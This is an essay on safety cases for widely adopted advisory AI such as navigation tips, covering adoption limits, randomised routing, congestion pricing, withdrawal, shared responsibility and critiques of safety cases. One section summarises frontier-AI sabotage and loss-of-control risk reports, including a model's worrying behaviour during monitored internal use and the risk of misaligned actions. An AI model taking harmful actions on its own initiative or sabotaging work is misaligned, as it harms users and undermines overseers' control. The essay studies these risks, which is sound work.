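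Randomising the advice lets more people use the service. Suppose a share a of all drivers follow the app, with a at least 2/7, and everyone else keeps to their usual road. Traffic divides evenly if the app sends this fraction of its users to B:

0.3 + 0.2/a

That is 70% of users at half adoption and 50% at full adoption. The developer still has to estimate a, but mistakes do much less damage than with the plain tip. If the app assumed 50% adoption when the true figure was 80%, the average trip would take 62.3 minutes, compared with 80.7 minutes under the plain tip.

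A company can also randomise in ways that harm everyone else. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) simulated 200 drivers on two identical roads for 300 days. Each day, drivers could choose their own road or let a company route their vehicle, and companies earned money in proportion to their market share. One successful strategy was to divide the company's vehicles unevenly between the roads and choose at random each day which road got more of them, so independent drivers could not tell which road would be faster. The company gave the faster road to the customers who were hardest to keep.

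Randomised routing attracted drivers who would otherwise have stayed independent, but it made trips longer on average and much less predictable. Against a rival that balanced traffic, a company did slightly better by randomising than by balancing too, so competition discouraged balancing. Jamróz and colleagues then made part of each company's reward depend on the average travel time of all drivers. When this counted about as much as market share, balancing became competitive again. These simulations mostly assume that companies know exactly how each driver feels about them, which makes randomising easier than it would be in practice. They still show that a safety case has to specify what the randomisation is for and measure its effect on non-users.

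Congestion pricing charges drivers for the delay they cause to others. In the earlier motorway example, the average trip is shortest when 500 of the 1,000 drivers use the short road. One more driver there adds 0.06 minutes to each of those 500 trips, or 30 minutes in total. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time makes the two roads equally attractive at that split, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45.

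If every driver values time equally, though, no driver is better off until the city spends the toll revenue. Those on the motorway still take 60 minutes, and those on the short road pay for the time they save. In reality, people with less money are more likely to end up on the motorway. An app developer usually can't set tolls, but it can rank congested roads as if they were slower, as Google did in its ten-city trial.

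Using several models may reduce correlated errors less than expected. The three models in Spiro's forecasting study were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of traders, although the study probably overestimates how correlated their errors were. A developer who relies on diversity in a safety case should therefore measure it instead of counting suppliers. Using several models may also give some users a weaker model than they would otherwise get. And diversity doesn't prevent crowding if all the models correctly report that the same road is empty.

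Withdrawal removes the benefits along with the harm. If the developer withdrew the two-road tip at 20% adoption and all its users went back to their usual roads, the average trip would take almost six minutes longer. Withdrawal may also fail to restore the earlier environment. On X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. When researchers replaced the harmful warning to AI commuters, almost all of them switched to the other road on the same day. A gradual withdrawal might avoid this but would prolong the harm. The developer could rehearse a withdrawal while adoption is low, but a rehearsal would not reveal the effect of habits that take years to form.

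### Assumptions about use in frontier AI reports

Frontier model developers already make some assumptions about how people use their models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview, which only a few outside customers could use at the time, might take harmful actions on its own initiative. Anthropic calls the likelihood of such harm "sensitive to model capabilities and usage patterns". It considers the harm very unlikely if people heavily review the work of models that can't reliably do complex technical tasks, and more likely if organisations routinely use models for important technical work with little oversight.

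The assessment also depends on limited access. Anthropic left out risks from external use because the model was not generally available, an assumption about adoption that general release would invalidate. It described wide deployment inside the company and a small group of customers outside it, but gave no numbers for either. It also excluded "honest mistakes" from the threat, so harm from well-meant advice that too many people follow would be outside its scope. That is reasonable for a report about sabotage, but a developer could not reuse the report's conclusion for a navigation or trading assistant.

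Experience after release can also be evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR added that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are useful evidence about a model that might misbehave at any time, but they would be much weaker evidence about effects that appear only when more people rely on the model or that take a year to develop.

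According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier Anthropic report extended its conclusion to future models within a "specified scope of applicability". A developer of advisory AI could add an adoption range to such a scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment and "recurrent authorization" because Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use. Each new adoption range for the tip could require its own authorisation.

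### Who is responsible for a combined effect

A developer can fairly object that it doesn't own the roads and can't see how many drivers follow other apps. A road authority is also better placed to decide how many minutes some drivers may lose so that others can save time. But the authority doesn't know what the next version of an app will recommend and can't change it. British nuclear regulation made operators demonstrate safety for a similar reason.

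The developer and the authority can therefore divide the work. The developer shows what its advice does at each adoption share and proves that it can reduce its own share when necessary. The authority measures the combined share, sets the limit and divides it among the services. Somebody has to divide the limit because five apps could each have a sound safety case for up to 25% of drivers, which would add up to 125%. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of approved safety cases that would let oversight bodies compare systems. If the cases stated adoption limits, these bodies could easily see when the limits for one road added up to too much.

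Assigning blame afterwards is harder. Suppose two apps each get 40% of drivers to follow the tip. Either one alone would shorten the average trip from 66.4 minutes to 61, but together they lengthen it to 80.7. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own app would be harmless if the other stopped. Either could end the harm by withdrawing, but the first to withdraw would probably lose users to its rival. A rule agreed in advance, such as equal cuts for both once the combined share reaches the limit, would avoid this standoff. The authority might have to impose it on competing companies.

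Several companies may also contribute to a single product. Barrett and colleagues found that organisations building on frontier models would benefit from a "component" safety case for the model, which they could use in their own safety arguments, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. For advisory AI, the component case could report how similarly copies of the model respond to the same message. The app's developer would remain responsible for the message, the display and the number of users. If an update made the copies behave more alike, the model's provider would have to tell the app's developer, who could then lower the adoption limit until new tests were complete.

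### Whether lost time is a safety problem

Some safety engineers may feel that longer trips, higher rents and less varied films do not belong in a safety case. Fearnley and Habli describe a traditional definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has undergone "concept creep" in discussions of AI, expanding to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as reduced emotional wellbeing.

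Fearnley and Habli do not take a position on whether broadening the concept of safety is good or bad overall. A broader concept can make developers say exactly which harms they have considered and why they accept some of them, but it has also caused disputes within the field. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

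Many effects of wide adoption fit the traditional definition. Leonia's police could not reach calls quickly enough, which put people's health at risk, and the extra emissions in simulated Rome would harm the environment. A one-minute increase in the average trip and a rent increase do not fit, although both can matter more to the people affected than a small risk of injury.

The developer can cover both safety and travel time, while keeping them distinct, in an assurance case for the tip. Engineers already use that term for the same kind of structured argument about properties other than safety, such as security. One branch could cover crashes and delays to ambulances, and another could cover travel time. Each branch would have its own limit, and the stricter limit would determine the cap. Separate limits also make it harder to offset an ambulance delay against a few seconds saved by each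 of thousands of commuters.

### Whether safety cases give false assurance

The more general criticism is that safety cases may not make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method themselves, call the evidence for its value poor. The main review of its effectiveness relied on existing literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. The three researchers also take seriously the danger of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe overlook signs that it isn't. Critics have proposed spending the money on detailed, compulsory standards instead of safety cases.

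Habli and his co-authors do not conclude that safety cases fail. Few safety practices have good evidence behind them, because serious accidents are rare and no company will develop the same product twice to compare methods. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins identifies two common weaknesses: writing the case only after the system is finished, and treating it as a paperwork exercise. The official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft described the result as "paper safety".

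The same dispute has arisen over frontier AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case serves that purpose, since the people writing it should gather evidence about risks from the start of development. They accept that a case written only to justify a release could become a rubber stamp. They are sceptical of another proposal, to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because the UK Ministry of Defence and others have considered and rejected risk cases.

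Adoption limits address part of this criticism, because an outsider can check whether a service has passed 25%. But a precise number can discourage people from looking further. The hypothetical developer could have correctly reported 20% adoption every week while regular B drivers lost half an hour. A reviewer might have found the problem by asking over what period the developer measured adoption.

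Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recommend comparing rival explanations of how safety cases work, including unfavourable ones. Researchers could do this for advisory AI on a small scale by giving several teams the same flawed plan for a tip service. Some teams would write an adoption-limited safety case and others would follow a compulsory checklist. The researchers could then count how many teams in each group noticed that most users travel at the same time.
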